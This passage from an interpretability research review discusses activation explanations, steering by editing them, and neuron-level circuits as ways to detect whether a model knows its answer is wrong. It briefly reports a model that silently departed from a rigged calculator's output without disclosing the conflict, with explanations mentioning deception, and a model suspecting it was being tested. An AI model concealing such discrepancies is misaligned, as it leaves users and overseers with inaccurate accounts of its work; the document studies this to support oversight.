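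### How far can the explanations be trusted?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations on tasks where they knew what the activation should contain. The explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly, as on one classification test where the score rose from 83% to 86%. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling them or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only a little worse, so the reconstructor seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

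Editing the explanations could change what the model did. In one experiment, the model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a couplet that fitted the edit. A second experiment gives better evidence because the edit didn't simply promote a word the researchers had inserted. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the resulting edit to the activation made odd answers much more common.

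However, the explanations often contain false statements about the input, and training didn't make these less frequent. An explanation might name a specific book when the text only concerns the same historical period. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

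One case comes close to recovering correctness. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanation at the answer token referred to deception and an awareness of incorrectness, which the researchers interpret as the model noticing the discrepancy. A separate analysis of latents confirmed that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool.

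That analysis supports the explanation's account of where 491 came from, but not its claim about awareness. It is also unclear what "incorrectness" refers to, because the model's answer was arithmetically correct but misreported what the tool had returned. A single example can't show which of these the activation represents, or whether the verbalizer merely added a plausible remark.

A property that an explanation omits may still be present in the activation. In one safety test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but explanations of neighbouring tokens often didn't mention this. To test properly whether explanations capture correctness, researchers could generate them at the end of many right and wrong answers to the same questions, then score each one for signs that the model considers its answer wrong. The person or model scoring them shouldn't see the question,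 or they could judge the answer for themselves. If these scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well than a linear probe on the same activations, the explanations would be omitting some of the available information.

### Neurons as an alternative to a learned dictionary

The other option is to study the neurons directly. A layer's neuron values fully determine its MLP output, so this approach has no reconstruction error. If an MLP computes a weak or rare sign that an answer is wrong, its neurons contain that sign, whatever the sign's variance.

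Arora and colleagues tested how many neurons a simple task needs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The parents" and measured how much it preferred the right verb form ("are") to the wrong one ("is"). They then kept a chosen set of neurons, a *circuit*, and replaced all other neuron values with their averages. If $m$ is the preference for the right form, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all averaged})}$$

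For example, if the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.8 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for a faithfulness close to 1. Sparse autoencoders needed about the same number of units.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which mix the contributions of all the neurons. Using the neurons' own values made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence eliminated the remaining difference.

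Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

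Both experiments involve right and wrong answers, and the neurons they identify help the model produce the right one. Neither experiment shows that any neuron represents whether an answer is right. For example, the "say a capital" neuron could be just as active when the model names the wrong capital.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with latents, random text makes this an easy test. A harder test used the descriptions to predict the neuron's value at each token, then replaced the real values with the predictions. In the range where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage from removing it, measured against the most that could be restored.

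Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata's preliminary audit found that about 7% of neurons had two related functions and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some neurons appeared to have a second function only because of the tools used to study them. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated uses until it turned out that it often predicts the word "boat", which a tool that looks only at earlier text would miss. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

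These findings don't imply that there is a correctness neuron. A model can have neurons that are easy to describe and still spread its information about correctness over thousands of them. Neurons also cover only the MLPs, and attention could carry some of that information between tokens without any single neuron representing it. Anyone searching through 459,000 neurons, each with a positive and a negative side, would also have to score the best ones on new questions, just as in a search through latents.

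Such a search would still be worth doing, because it could help explain why searches through latents have found so little. If a single neuron distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, but no latent in an autoencoder trained on that layer's MLP did, the autoencoder would have lost the signal or split it across latents. If no single neuron did either, but a probe on all of them together did, the more likely explanation would be that the model itself spreads the information across neurons. In that case, changing the autoencoder's training target might not produce a single correctness latent.
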